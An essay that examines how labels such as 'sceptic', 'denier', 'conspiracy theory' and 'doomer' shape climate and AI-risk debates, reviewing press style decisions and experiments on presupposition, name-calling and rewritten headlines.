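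By 2006 journalists were applying the religious imagery to the other side. They wrote that Rupert Murdoch had "seen the light" on climate change and that Prime Minister John Howard was among the last sceptics to show signs of "recanting". Jaspal and colleagues say in one place that people increasingly rejected "sceptic" as a name for themselves by 2006, and in another that they increasingly embraced it. In their examples, the federal industry minister accepted the description, while a Liberal leader in the state of Victoria refused it. Fifty articles are too few to settle the matter. Nerlich (2015), in *Climate scepticism in Australia*, acknowledges that the sample is small and leaves out blogs and every article that discussed sceptics without using the phrase.

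### "Denier" and the Holocaust comparison

The same Australian articles record an early dispute over "denier". In 2006 a geologist, Chris Sharples, said he preferred to call these people "contrarians" rather than sceptics, because sceptics ask for evidence before they reach a conclusion. A Sydney columnist wrote more bluntly that "the vocal deniers" were shrinking like the Wicked Witch of the West. Another columnist, Christopher Pearson, replied that the label had turned sceptics into "the moral equivalent of anti-Semites", in the company of the Holocaust denier David Irving.

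The sentence Pearson objected to did not mention the Holocaust, so he was reading a lot into one word. A few months later, in February 2007, the American columnist Ellen Goodman made the comparison explicitly. She wrote in the *Boston Globe* that global warming deniers were now on a par with Holocaust deniers, though one group denied the past and the other the present and the future. Critics such as Stanley Cohen reject the comparison because of that difference. After Goodman's column, people who took offence at "denier" could point to a prominent writer who had intended the comparison.

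Some campaigners for climate action disliked the word for the same reason. The blogger Joseph Romm regretted its echo of the Holocaust and proposed "delayer" and "disinformer", although "disinformer" accuses people of spreading falsehoods on purpose, which is arguably worse. Lindzen told the BBC in 2010 that he preferred "denier" to "skeptic", because being sceptical of something implies that there is a strong presumptive case for it, and he thought there was no such case for dangerous warming. He evidently took the noun to mean no more than the verb "deny", which leaves open who is right, but few other people heard it that way.

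The best argument for the word "denial" came from cases of paid advocacy. A Common Dreams article (2009) quoted a letter from an American electricity company that feared a carbon tax. The company had given $100,000 to the climate sceptic Patrick Michaels and had asked other utilities for more. The article defended "denial" as a precise description of both people who are paid to dispute climate change and those who repeat their material. The letter is good evidence about funding, but it doesn't show that Michaels said anything he disbelieved, and it is even weaker evidence about newspaper readers who found him persuasive.

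It was also not always clear what a "denier" denied. A reader of Yale Climate Connections commented that people had called him one although he accepted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would directly warm the planet by about 1.2°C. He expected feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and water vapour, to add another 0.6°C, for a total of 1.8°C. Others expected them to add 1.8°C, for a total of 3°C. He may well have been wrong, but he disputed only the amount of warming. The American senator James Inhofe, who was also called a denier, said that global warming was a hoax.

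### The exchange in PNAS

In 2010 Anderegg, Prall and colleagues published *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They wanted to measure how far experts agreed that human emissions had caused much of the warming of the previous half century. They collected 1,372 names from public documents rather than surveying researchers. Researchers counted as "convinced by the evidence" if they had helped write the physical science report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or had signed one of four statements supporting the consensus, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed a statement expressing doubt. The team then used Google Scholar to look up how much each person had published and how often others cited their work.

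The convinced group included 97 percent of the leading researchers, and only one of the top fifty was unconvinced. The result hardly changed when the team left out people who qualified only by having worked on the IPCC report. Anderegg and colleagues also point to a survey of 3,146 American earth scientists by Doran and Zimmerman, which found 97 percent agreement among those actively publishing on climate. The two results support each other, since a survey can include people who never sign public statements.

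Critics suggested that journals were suppressing the doubters' work, which would make publication counts misleading. Anderegg and colleagues replied that nobody had produced data showing this. They also compared qualifications, which do not depend on journals. In a sample of the unconvinced group, 30 percent had no documented doctorate in a natural science, against an estimated 5 percent in a comparable sample of published climate researchers.

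The quarrel over names began because the team had listed "climate denier" among the article's key terms. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff, who study how people communicate about climate change, objected in a letter to PNAS that the term was moralistic and recalled Holocaust denial. They also thought that the unconvinced group combined people who should be kept separate. They used "contrarian" for someone who attacks a supposedly false consensus, often with industry money or for ideological reasons. They excluded people who simply find the science unconvincing, or who accept it but dislike the proposed policies. They warned that indiscriminate use of such terms would "further polarize views on climate change" and reduce news coverage to "tit-for-tat finger-pointing".

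In *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) answered that they had sorted people by what they had signed because anyone could check it. They said that separating sceptics from contrarians and deniers would have meant judging each person's motives and funding. They had mentioned all three words when describing earlier research but had used none of them in their methods or results. They also said that calling the whole unconvinced group "contrarians" could polarise the debate.

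The reply is mostly convincing on the categories. A signature is a crude measure, and one researcher complained that the team had classed him as unconvinced because of a 1992 statement, but signing is at least a public act. Anderegg and colleagues make too much of finding only three of the 1,372 people in both groups. This shows that people rarely sign opposing statements, but the unconvinced could still have disagreed with each other about almost everything.

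Anderegg and colleagues' defence of the key term is weaker. They said that denialism was "well established in the literature" and cited Diethelm and McKee, who define it by a set of rhetorical tactics. But the study did not examine anyone's tactics. It counted signatures and publications, which show that a consensus existed, and had no data on whether a given dissenter was evading the evidence.

Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, doubts that the literature is an independent authority. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*, he suggests that campaigners and journalists coined the term "denier", that like-minded scholars took it up, and that campaigners and journalists then cited those scholars to show it was well established. He admits that its exact origin is hard to trace. The National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends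 the teaching of evolution and climate science, says it uses the word descriptively and for consistency with established usage. Following established usage helps readers understand the word, but it can't make the word neutral.

### "Deniers" in the title of a journal article

Two years later *Nature Climate Change* published "Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers", by Paul Bain and three colleagues. They wanted to persuade people who rejected climate science to act on it anyway. One study compared the usual messages about the reality and risks of climate change with messages about how action could make people warmer towards each other and help society develop. They thought the messages about social benefits might work better with deniers.

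The title annoyed the people the article was about. Curry (2012), a climate scientist who often criticised the mainstream, responded in a post, *Analyzing people who talk about AGW denialism* (AGW is anthropogenic global warming), that somebody ought to study the authors. Scientists with no sympathy for the sceptics also objected. *When a Science Journal Uses Loaded Language*, by the journalist Keith Kloor, quotes two from the Met Office, Britain's weather service. Richard Betts called the label "unnecessarily inflammatory", and Doug McNeall found it hard to believe that the authors did not know the word's effect. Kloor compared the title to a public health article about promoting a healthy diet for "fatsos".

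The comparison is funny but inexact, because "fatso" doesn't imply anything about who is right. A closer objection is that the title applied a word for evasive conduct to ordinary members of the public, many of whom had perhaps heard little about the evidence and so had never evaded it. The abstract described their number as "sizeable (and growing)", which made it even odder to insult them. But Bain and colleagues were writing for other researchers, and campaigners could use their findings without using their title.

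Researchers who look for a milder word also have problems. An addendum to *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, a study of who gets into the news, explains that its authors chose "contrarian" because it is "not negatively charged". Keith Seitter, the executive director of the American Meteorological Society, had already listed "contrarians" and "deniers" as insults used by one side, and "warmist" and "alarmist" as insults used by the other. The addendum's authors also drew their contrarians from three lists, one of which was a "global warming denier database".

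### Do labels polarise the debate?

The fullest case against all these words is Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman's 2015 review, *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*. They examined academic articles and selected online literature, according to Cambridge Network's *Lose the labels in climate change debate*. They conclude that labels "isolate, exclude, ignore, and dismiss" people of every opinion and keep them out of constructive discussion. They also criticise academics, who they think should have spent less effort on dividing doubters into ever finer categories and more on finding out why people doubt.

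In an article for The Conversation, Howarth and Sharman argue that labels are pejorative, so they encourage people to judge speakers and ignore their reasons. They think labels also mark out the extremes, and that people at the extremes then become more attached to their group and less willing to talk. Once a person has a label, they add, others can dismiss whatever that person says next and may not notice if the person's opinion changes. They also argue that a single word can't capture views that vary between people and countries, and note that the many people who take no part in the argument have no label.

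All of this is plausible, and the last point is plainly true. But a literature review can't show that labels cause polarisation. It gathers what others have argued and observed, and they mostly observed hostility and name-calling occurring together. The hostility may have come first, since people who already despise each other insult each other, or party politics could have produced both. Howarth and Sharman partly concede this when they write that labels are "both reflecting and helping to frame" an antagonistic debate.

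Nisbet makes a narrower prediction that would be easier to test. He thinks "denier" repels people in the middle, who judge a dispute partly by how each side behaves. He also describes campaigners using labels to discipline their allies. When the *New York Times* columnist Joe Nocera, who accepted climate science, supported an oil pipeline, Romm counted him among the "climate ignorati". Nisbet expected other campaigners to call him a "confusionist" for objecting to "denier". Conservative bloggers had already called him a "warmist".

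### What the editors decided

Journalists had to choose a label for these people while researchers still disagreed about one. In November 2014 the *New York Times* described Inhofe as "a prominent skeptic of climate change". Two days later a reporter for the American public broadcaster NPR called him one of the leading climate change deniers in Congress. The Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, best known for debunking claims about the paranormal, responded with an open letter, *Deniers are not Skeptics* (2014). Forty-eight of its fellows, including the television presenter Bill Nye, signed it. They argued that proper scepticism promotes scientific inquiry, whereas denial rejects ideas in advance without considering them objectively.

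The signatories wanted to reclaim the word "skeptic" for themselves. According to The New York Times, the physicist Mark Boslough began the campaign after being annoyed for years to hear it applied to people who, in his words, "do not embrace the scientific method". The argument works well enough for Inhofe, since a man who calls global warming a hoax isn't suspending judgement. It works less well as a general rule, because a reporter on a deadline can find out what someone has said about the climate but will seldom know whether that person considered the evidence first.

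In September 2015 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, gave the letter writers half of what they wanted. Poynter (2015) reports that the editors told staff to avoid both "skeptics" and "deniers" and to write "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science". The editors' reasons were that scientists who debunk mysticism consider themselves the real sceptics, and that "denier" recalls Holocaust denial. Northward Ho's *I have no doubt AP got this wrong* (2015) reports the second reason and disputes it.

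The change satisfied neither side. Media Matters' *Experts Criticize Associated Press For Disavowing Term "Climate Change Denier"* (2015) collected complaints that "doubters" gave undeserved legitimacy to people who refuse to acknowledge a consensus. A contributor to the conservative site Ricochet was glad to see the end of "deniers", sorry to lose "skeptics", and called the result "half a loaf". The AP's science reporter Seth Borenstein, who had advised on the change, told Inside Climate News that he too preferred the longer phrase. It was more precise but did not fit in a headline. For politicians, he recommended quoting what they had said, such as Inhofe's remark about a hoax. A quotation is better than any of the nouns because readers can judge what the senator is denying.

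The *Guardian*, by contrast, told its writers in May 2019 to replace "climate sceptic" with "climate science denier", in a revision that also recommended "climate crisis". According to EcoWatch's *Is It 'Climate Crisis' or 'Climate Change'?*, the new guide cited the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines a sceptic as "a seeker of the truth" who has not yet reached definite conclusions. That is a reason to stop using "sceptic" for people whose minds are made up, but not to call all of them deniers. An article in The Conversation made a similar criticism and proposed to distinguish sceptics and agnostics from deniers, and to divide deniers into the naive, the conspiracists and the opportunists. Reporters could probably apply the first distinction, but the finer ones again require them to know people's motives.

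NPR returned to the question in 2023, when a reader objected to the headline "Election skeptics may follow Tucker Carlson out of Fox News" and insisted that people who rejected Joe Biden's victory in 2020 were deniers. An NPR producer defended "skeptics", saying that "there are levels of skepticism" and that some people have doubts but accept the result in the end. In *The difference between skeptics and deniers*, NPR's public editor, who reviews its journalism on behalf of the audience, agreed with the reader that the people who stormed the Capitol were deniers. The public editor reasoned that courts and investigators had examined the election so thoroughly that it was hard to believe anyone could still be a mere sceptic, but thought the headline would have been better with neither word. The historian interviewed for the story had used neither and spoke instead of distrust among part of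 the Fox audience.

| Who | Year | Word to avoid | Preferred wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee for Skeptical Inquiry | 2014 | "Skeptic" | "Denier" | Real sceptics consider the evidence |
| Associated Press | 2015 | Both | "Climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science" | Real sceptics object to one word, and the other recalls the Holocaust |
| *Guardian* | 2019 | "Climate sceptic" | "Climate science denier" | A sceptic is "a seeker of the truth" |
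| NPR's public editor | 2023 | Both, in the disputed headline | The interviewed expert's own terms | The headline did not tell readers what the story was about |

All four were reluctant to use the word "sceptic" too freely, but they differed over what should replace it. The election was an easier case than the climate, because "Biden won" is one specific proposition with a yes-or-no answer, while "climate change" covers many. The AP also seems to have moved towards specific descriptions. According to NPR, by 2023 it advised describing what people believed, for instance that they do not agree with mainstream science that the climate is changing.

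### Changes in usage and changes in belief

Jaspal and colleagues found that by 2013 "climate denier" was on course to become more common in the English-language press than almost every rival term except "climate sceptic". Scholars still use "denial", but have broadened its meaning. *Foundations of climate change denial*, a review from November 2025, includes "policy denial" along with denial of the warming and of its causes. One of the studies it discusses sorted 255,499 documents from think tanks and blogs by the claims they made, and "climate solutions won't work" was among the main types. Some people say this in bad faith to delay any action, but others have looked at a particular carbon tax and concluded that it will fail, a conclusion that atmospheric physics can't disprove.

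E&E News reported that environmental groups were using "deniers" in appeals for money, and quoted a commentator who said such a "frame war" ends when the opponents back off and start using your language. By that standard the label largely failed. Most of the people it named, with occasional exceptions like Lindzen, went on objecting to it, and the AP told its reporters not to use it.

There is also little sign that the word taught the public what scientists thought. In a 2013 survey reported in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, 42 percent of American adults believed that most scientists think global warming is happening, and 22 percent put the agreement above 80 percent. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, from 2017, reports that recent studies put the public's estimate of that agreement at about 57 to 67 percent. These figures measure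 different things, so they can't show a rise or a fall, but after years of talk about "deniers" the public's estimate was still far below the 97 percent that researchers had found.

The label may still have affected who was invited to speak. In September 2018 the BBC accepted that it got its coverage of climate change "wrong too often" and told staff they did not need a "denier" to balance the debate, as Lethal Heating's *From now, house style guide recommends terms such as 'climate crisis'* (2019) recounts. But an editor using the word "sceptic" could have reached the same decision by noticing that inviting one guest from each side misrepresents a 97 percent consensus.

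In 2012 Bain and colleagues described the number of deniers as growing, but by 2024 confidence in climate science had risen in many regions of the world. Neither trend is enough to establish whether the harsher vocabulary helped or hurt, because extreme weather, party politics and publicity about the consensus all changed during the same years. To isolate the effect of a word, researchers have to give similar readers texts that differ only in the wording.

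## Experiments on labels and name-calling since 2013

Experimenters have tested the effects of presuppositions in advertisements, insults under a blog post, the phrase "conspiracy theory" and headlines on climate articles. Their results are mixed, partly because the experiments measured different things. A word can make a text seem more effective, or make people less willing to open it, without changing what they believe.

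### Presupposing and asserting

If hearers tend to accommodate whatever a sentence presupposes, a presupposed claim should persuade better than an asserted one. A research team tested this in three experiments in German, published in 2023. Participants read two-sentence texts. The second sentence either contained a word that triggers a presupposition or did not. The first either supported the presupposition or stayed neutral, which left readers to accommodate it themselves. Every participant saw all four combinations and rated each text from 1 to 7 on how motivating, influential, trustworthy and relevant it was. The average of the four ratings was the persuasiveness score.

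The first experiment used "too" in advertisements for green products. An advertisement that tells "you too" to replace plastic bottles presupposes that other people already do. The second used "again" in advertisements for medicines, where it presupposed that the customer had a deficiency to make up. The third used politicians' statements about equal opportunities. It compared verbs like "know", which presuppose that the clause after them is true, with verbs like "think", which don't.

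| Trigger | Participants | Texts | Effect of the trigger after a neutral sentence | Effect after a supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Too" | 124 | 20 green advertisements | +0.23 points | −0.09 (not significant) |
| "Again" | 83 | 24 medicine advertisements | +0.33 points | −0.26 points |
| Verbs like "know" | 76 | 24 political statements | +0.59 points | +0.05 (not significant) |

After a neutral sentence, every trigger made the advertisements more persuasive, as predicted. The gain was about 0.15 standard deviations for "too", a little over 0.2 for "again" and about 0.5 for the verbs. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. After a supporting sentence, the triggers gave no advantage, and "again" made the advertisements less persuasive. Someone who reads the headline "The rise of AI denialism"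 is in much the same position as the readers of the neutral version, since nothing has come before it.

The researchers also predicted that new presuppositions would work best on readers who cared most about the topic, but neither concern for the environment nor concern about feminism had the expected effect, and health consciousness showed only a weak trend. Most participants already sympathised with the messages, so the experiments provide little evidence about readers who reject what a text presupposes, who are the most important readers in the AI debate.

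The comparison is also uneven because, after a neutral opening sentence, the version with the trigger gave readers more information. Removing "too" leaves the advertisement with nothing about other customers, and replacing "know" with "think" makes the text report a politician's opinion without endorsing it. A fairer comparison would be with a text that gave the information in its first sentence and did not presuppose it in its second. Calculations from the published averages put presupposing ahead by roughly 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.7 in the third, but level in the second. This check is only rough, because the opening sentences also differed in other ways.

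In the third experiment, an eye-tracker recorded how long people spent on each sentence. They spent 3.8 seconds on the sentences with "know" after a neutral opening and 2.6 seconds after a supporting one. The longer reading time seems to conflict with Lombardi Vallauri's proposal that presuppositions persuade because readers process them shallowly. He could reply that readers spent the extra time reconstructing the background and had less attention left for judging it. The persuasiveness ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and people can rate a text as persuasive without believing it.

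Readers may not notice that a text has told them something. Masia, Garassino and colleagues (2023), in *Recalling presupposed information*, showed 117 native speakers lightly edited tweets by Italian politicians and asked after each one whether it had contained a certain piece of information, on a scale from "certainly yes" to "certainly not". One tweet used a definite description, "the approval of the superbonus by the government", while its counterpart stated that the government had approved the superbonus. According to the team's statistical model, a reader had an 86 percent chance of answering "certainly yes" when a tweet asserted the information and a 54 percent chance when a definite description presupposed it.

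The verb "continue" gave a modest difference in the other direction, with 61 percent for the presupposed version and 53 percent for the asserted one. Clumsy wording may explain this, since the asserted versions needed phrases like "has postponed and is postponing". The result for definite descriptions is more relevant here because "the rise of AI denialism" has the same form. If it carries over, readers will often be unsure whether the headline contained the claim that denialism is on the rise, which makes the claim harder to object to. But Masia and colleagues only asked participants what a tweet contained, not whether it was true.

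### Nouns for people

"Doomer", "denialist" and "alarmist" are all nouns for people, and a noun may make a person's view seem more lasting than a verb would. In 1999 the psychologists Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told five- and seven-year-olds about characters such as a girl who eats carrots whenever she can. Children who also heard that she was a "carrot-eater" were more likely to think she would keep eating carrots, even if her family tried to stop her. In 2004 Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji found that adults judged other people's preferences to be stronger and more lasting when those people were described with nouns. Adults also judged their own preferences this way after describing themselves with nouns.

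On this evidence, calling Jones a doomer should make her opinion look more lasting than it may be, and someone who calls herself a doomer may come to hold the view more firmly. Both predictions are extrapolations, because the experiments used harmless phrases like "carrot-eater" rather than insults for people with disputed beliefs.

Research on voting shows how hard it can be to establish the effects of nouns. Christopher Bryan and colleagues had reported that asking people about being "a voter", instead of about voting, raised turnout. Another team tried the wording on a much larger scale and found no effect. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, replied that choices in the design and analysis of a repeat study can make a sound finding appear to fail. They added that researchers have a career incentive to publish failed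 replications, which overturn settled knowledge and attract attention. The warning is fair, but scientists also have an incentive to defend their own findings, as Bryan was doing. The dispute is about whether a noun motivates people, so it doesn't bear directly on the carrot-eater result, which is about whether a noun makes a trait look permanent.

### Insults under a blog post

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014, *The "Nasty Effect"*) gave a representative sample of Americans the same balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. Half saw polite comments below the post, and half saw comments that made the same points with name-calling added. One of the rude comments told anyone who did not see the benefits of nanotechnology, "you're an idiot". "Idiot" presupposes nothing about technology, so it is useful for testing contempt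 on its own.

The rude comments polarised readers' views of the risks of nanotechnology according to their religiosity and their existing support for the technology. According to Mother Jones (2013), readers who already thought the risks low became more certain of this after seeing the insults, and readers who thought them high moved further in that direction. The UW-Madison press release *Trolls win* (2013) adds that among people who saw the rude comments, highly religious readers were more likely than less religious ones to consider nanotechnology risky.

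In a radio interview, WFDD's *Nasty Effect*, Dominique Brossard, one of the researchers, first said that readers of the rude comments became polarised, but then said that they turned against nanotechnology. The second claim differs from the first because polarisation drives two groups apart rather than moving everybody in the same direction. The published abstract reports polarisation. The press coverage also left out the size of the effect, which matters as much as its direction.

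Accounts of the study disagree about how many people took part. Two of the researchers gave the number as 1,183 in an opinion piece, *The net effect of mischief makers* (2013), and Mother Jones reported the same number. The university's press release gives 2,338. The smaller number is more credible because it comes from the researchers and fits Brossard's "more than 1,000" on the radio. It is also almost half of 2,338, so that figure may be the size of a larger pool that supplied participants for other comparisons too.

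The researchers chose nanotechnology because few people knew much about it. Anderson and colleagues suggested that familiarity with a subject might weaken the effect of rudeness, since readers could also draw on what they already know. Dietram Scheufele, another member of the team, told Mother Jones that rude comments might well have a stronger effect in the climate debate, where readers already have values at stake. These arguments suggest that rudeness could have either a stronger or a weaker effect in the AI debate than it did with nanotechnology, because many people now use AI and have strong feelings about it, but few have studied the case for or against catastrophic risk.

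In 2020 researchers at the University of Zurich tried to replicate the study in German and reported the results in *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?"). Each of the 162 participants read about either nanotechnology, the original subject, or nuclear power. The effect appeared only for nuclear power, where it depended on what people already thought. This fits Scheufele's expectation better than the idea that familiarity protects readers.

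However, the Zurich study is too small to overturn the original. If its participants divided evenly, about 40 people read each version of each text. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. A polarising effect is even harder to detect because it requires comparing subgroups. The positive result for nuclear power could equally be a fluke. Failed replications are common in the field. According to the University of Zurich's *Large-Scale Study Successfully Replicates About Half of a Sample*, a systematic effort to repeat findings from the social and behavioural sciences succeeded for about half of them, and the effects were smaller on average than in the original studies.

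There is some, though not strong, evidence that insults push bystanders' opinions further apart, but it concerns rudeness in general. The original study didn't compare "idiot" with a milder noun, and using "doomer" in an otherwise courteous article may not have the same effect on readers.

### "Conspiracy theory" and disbelief

The best-studied discrediting label is "conspiracy theory". Like "denialist", it can make a claim look unworthy of a reply, and politicians have used it for that purpose. Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, tested whether the label makes people believe a claim less. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated the likelihood of various secret plots from 1 to 5. The questions called each plot a "conspiracy theory" for 67 participants and an "idea" for the other 83. Speculative plots received an average rating of 2.46 in both groups. Real plots, such as the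 American government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens, averaged 3.34 with the label and 3.23 without it. The label therefore went with slightly higher ratings for real plots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants might already have made up their minds about such things, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. He wrote a news article in which Canada's ruling party denied having used public money for its election campaign. Of 802 Americans, about half saw the headline "Conspiracy Theories Emerge in Wake of Canadian Election Result". The others saw "Corruption Allegations" instead of "Conspiracy Theories". Both groups rated the accusations from 1 to 7 on qualities such as plausibility. The averages were 4.81 with the label and 4.89 without it, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance.

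Wood's second experiment was large enough to make an effect much above 0.2 standard deviations unlikely. But it compared the label "conspiracy theory" with "allegations", which also expresses doubt because it implies that the charge is unproven. A plain headline such as "Governing party misused campaign money, opponents say" might have shown a larger gap. Wood had expected the label to lower belief. He suggests that films and television have made conspiracy theories somewhat glamorous, or that people now use the phrase for ordinary suspicions about politicians.

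In *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief* (2021), Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans and more questions. Participants gave their own opinion of each statement and also said whether other people would take it seriously, ridicule it or dismiss it. Only one of the 14 comparisons between "conspiracy theory" and "idea" was statistically significant, and only barely. With that many tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more often than not.

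In a memory check at the end, 42 people who had read only about "ideas" recalled reading about "conspiracy theories", while just one person made the opposite mistake. Readers apparently supply the label themselves, which might explain why adding it makes no difference. But when Douglas and colleagues excluded everyone who had misremembered, the two groups still did not differ. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

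Their other three studies tested the reverse, whether disbelief leads people to use the label. Among 199 British students, those who agreed less with a statement were more inclined to call it a conspiracy theory. The correlations were −0.17 and −0.22 on two sets of statements, so agreement accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the variation in labelling. Then 150 Americans rated pairs of statements, one more plausible than the other. One pair consisted of the claims that the US government caused the September 11 attacks and that it caused the 2004 Asian tsunami. Participants were more inclined to apply the label to the less plausible statements, and plausibility accounted for about 11 percent of the variation. In the last study, 151 people each saw either only plausible or only implausible statements, and plausibility accounted for 16 percent.

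Douglas and colleagues conclude that the label "conspiracy theory" is more likely a consequence of disbelief than a cause. The student study weakly supports this. The two experiments are harder to interpret because they varied the statements rather than people's beliefs. One implausible statement was that a black hole had swallowed a Malaysian airliner and the government was hiding it. People may call that a conspiracy theory because they disbelieve it, or because it better fits their idea of a conspiracy theory. Still, it is plausible that disbelief also leads people to use "denialist" and "hype". A writer who already thinks a forecast is wrong will find "hype" an apt word for it, and readers who see many such writers use the word may wrongly think it is influencing people.

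Three critics of Wood's paper later surveyed 1,000 American adults about the assassination of President Kennedy. Each person saw one of three statements and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 10. The critics reversed the scores for the statement that denied a conspiracy, so that a high score always meant belief that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone.

| Wording | People | Average belief in a conspiracy | Strong believers |
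|---|---|---|---|
| Others were involved | 335 | 6.25 | 47.8% |
| The "conspiracy theory" is justified: others were involved | 327 | 6.22 | 51.4% |
| The unjustified belief that others were involved is "just another conspiracy theory" | 338 | 4.78 | 29.6% |

The critics conclude that the bare label has little effect, as Wood found, but that dismissing a claim as "just" a conspiracy theory lowers belief considerably. The first and last versions differ by about half a standard deviation, but much of that may come from the reversed scoring. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Before the reversal, the last version averaged 10 − 4.78, or 5.22, so people leaned slightly towards agreeing with it too. If the true average belief were 5.5 and this tendency added about 0.7 points to every answer, the first version would score about 6.2. The last would score (10 − 5.5)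 + 0.7, or 5.2, which becomes 4.8 after the reversal. These scores are very close to the observed ones, even though the example assumes the label has no effect.

The last version also called the belief "unjustified", so the effect, if it is real, can't be attributed to the word "just" alone. The critics themselves advise caution about what changed people's answers.

Douglas and colleagues' other, stronger objection to Wood is that a label can silence people without changing their minds, which an anonymous survey won't detect. They describe a French experiment in which people wrote texts either supporting or criticising conspiracy theories about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Those who wrote in support felt more afraid of social exclusion. However, both groups worked with materials that used the label, so the fear may have come from the views themselves. To test the label's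 effect, researchers would have to ask people to defend the same view in public with and without the label, and compare how many declined.

The results also don't cover every discrediting phrase. Douglas and colleagues cite research in which "fake news" immediately affected how true people judged a report to be. Calling a report "fake news" means calling it false, while a conspiracy theory can turn out to be true. "Hype" used as a plain accusation resembles "fake news" in this respect, so it may have a stronger effect than "conspiracy theory".

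### Headlines rewritten for sceptics

People can also ignore an article altogether, and a headline that assumes they are wrong gives them a reason to. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) tested whether different headlines would attract more people who doubt that humans are warming the climate. They had Llama 3, an open-weight language model, rewrite the headlines of 58 articles so that they stayed true to the text but did not contradict someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. Eleven of the new headlines failed a trial with sceptics, and a professional fact-checker rejected another 19 as not accurate or relevant enough, which left 28.

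The team then showed 2,000 Americans a mock social media feed with either the original or the rewritten headlines. The participants included 469 sceptics and 1,414 people who accepted that humans are the main cause of warming. Everyone voted each headline up or down and bookmarked ten to read later.

Sceptics upvoted the climate articles 11 percentage points more often under the new headlines, and bookmarked them 7 points more often. The headlines affected sceptics more than believers on both measures, as Bago and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. But when they analysed the sceptics alone, only the rise in upvotes was statistically significant. They estimate that they would have needed about 1,000 sceptics, and many more headlines, to be reasonably sure of detecting a bookmark effect of that size. The new headlines did not significantly change what believers did.

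Each participant then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, whichever kind of headline they had seen, and some of that shift may have come from a wish to please the experimenters. The rewritten headline may have helped to get the article read, but it did not make the article more persuasive. The paper's abstract says that participants who engaged "as a result of this intervention" shifted their beliefs, which makes the rewriting sound more effective than it was. Some of the analyses also suggest that sceptics were more likely to regret a bookmark made under a rewritten headline, perhaps because the article was gloomier than they had expected.

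The rewriting changed the headlines' content as well as their presuppositions. One original headline began "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change" and added that studying birds could help. The new version, "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies", doesn't mention the climate, so sceptics may have upvoted it because they like birds. The model also turned "Climate science is sound. Satellite timelapse does not disprove sea level rise" into "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise", which a sceptic could take as support. Both new headlines passed the fact-checker, but they show that a writer can avoid annoying doubters by omitting the main claim.

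A cleaner test would keep a title's subject and remove only the judgment, for example by changing "The rise of AI denialism" to "Why some people doubt the claims made for AI". Doubters would have more reason to open an article with the second title, and its author could still argue in the text that they are wrong.

### From ordinary readers to AI researchers

A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment on how "doomer" or "AI hype" affects readers. The search did not cover "AI denialist", and it was too narrow to rule out a study elsewhere. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) concerns labels that tell readers AI wrote the text, not labels for people or their views.

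None of the experiments described here set out to recruit experts on the topic. The participants were mostly students, members of the public and people who answer online surveys for small payments. Douglas and colleagues warn that such samples contain few strong believers in conspiracies, so their results describe people with moderate opinions. Many people in the AI dispute hold firm opinions and have argued about the subject for years.

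Labels may have less influence on what experts believe. A researcher who has read the arguments about AI risk can judge for herself whether the evidence settles the matter, and she is likely to notice when a title presents it as settled. Wood similarly suggested that a label would matter most to people without a settled opinion. But an engineer who builds language models may know little about the theory behind extinction forecasts, and may rely on a word like "doomer" to decide whether to read any of it. The original nanotechnology result also suggests that strong commitments could make insults more polarising.

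Labels may threaten the reputations of experts more than those of the public. Someone who fills in an anonymous survey risks nothing by admitting to an unpopular belief, but a young researcher whose colleagues call her a doomer or a denialist could lose a job or a collaborator. She might keep quiet without changing her mind, and experiments that measure only belief would not detect that effect.

Researchers could test this directly. They could send AI scientists the same summary of an argument, describe its author to half of them as "a doomer" and to the rest as someone with a P(doom) of 15 percent, and ask whether they would read the full paper or sign a joint statement with the author. The main obstacle is recruiting enough scientists. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 400 people in each group. For an effect as small as the 0.07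 in Wood's second experiment, it needs about 3,200. Having each scientist rate many summaries would reduce the number needed, but people who saw "doomer" in half of them would soon guess what the study was about.

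## "Alarmist", "Luddite" and the first "AI risk deniers", 2009 to 2021

AI researchers had a low opinion of outside warnings long before the term P(doom) came into use. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to study the long-term future of AI. According to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the panel worked in three groups, on near-term issues, speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical questions. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent sceptics about AI risk.

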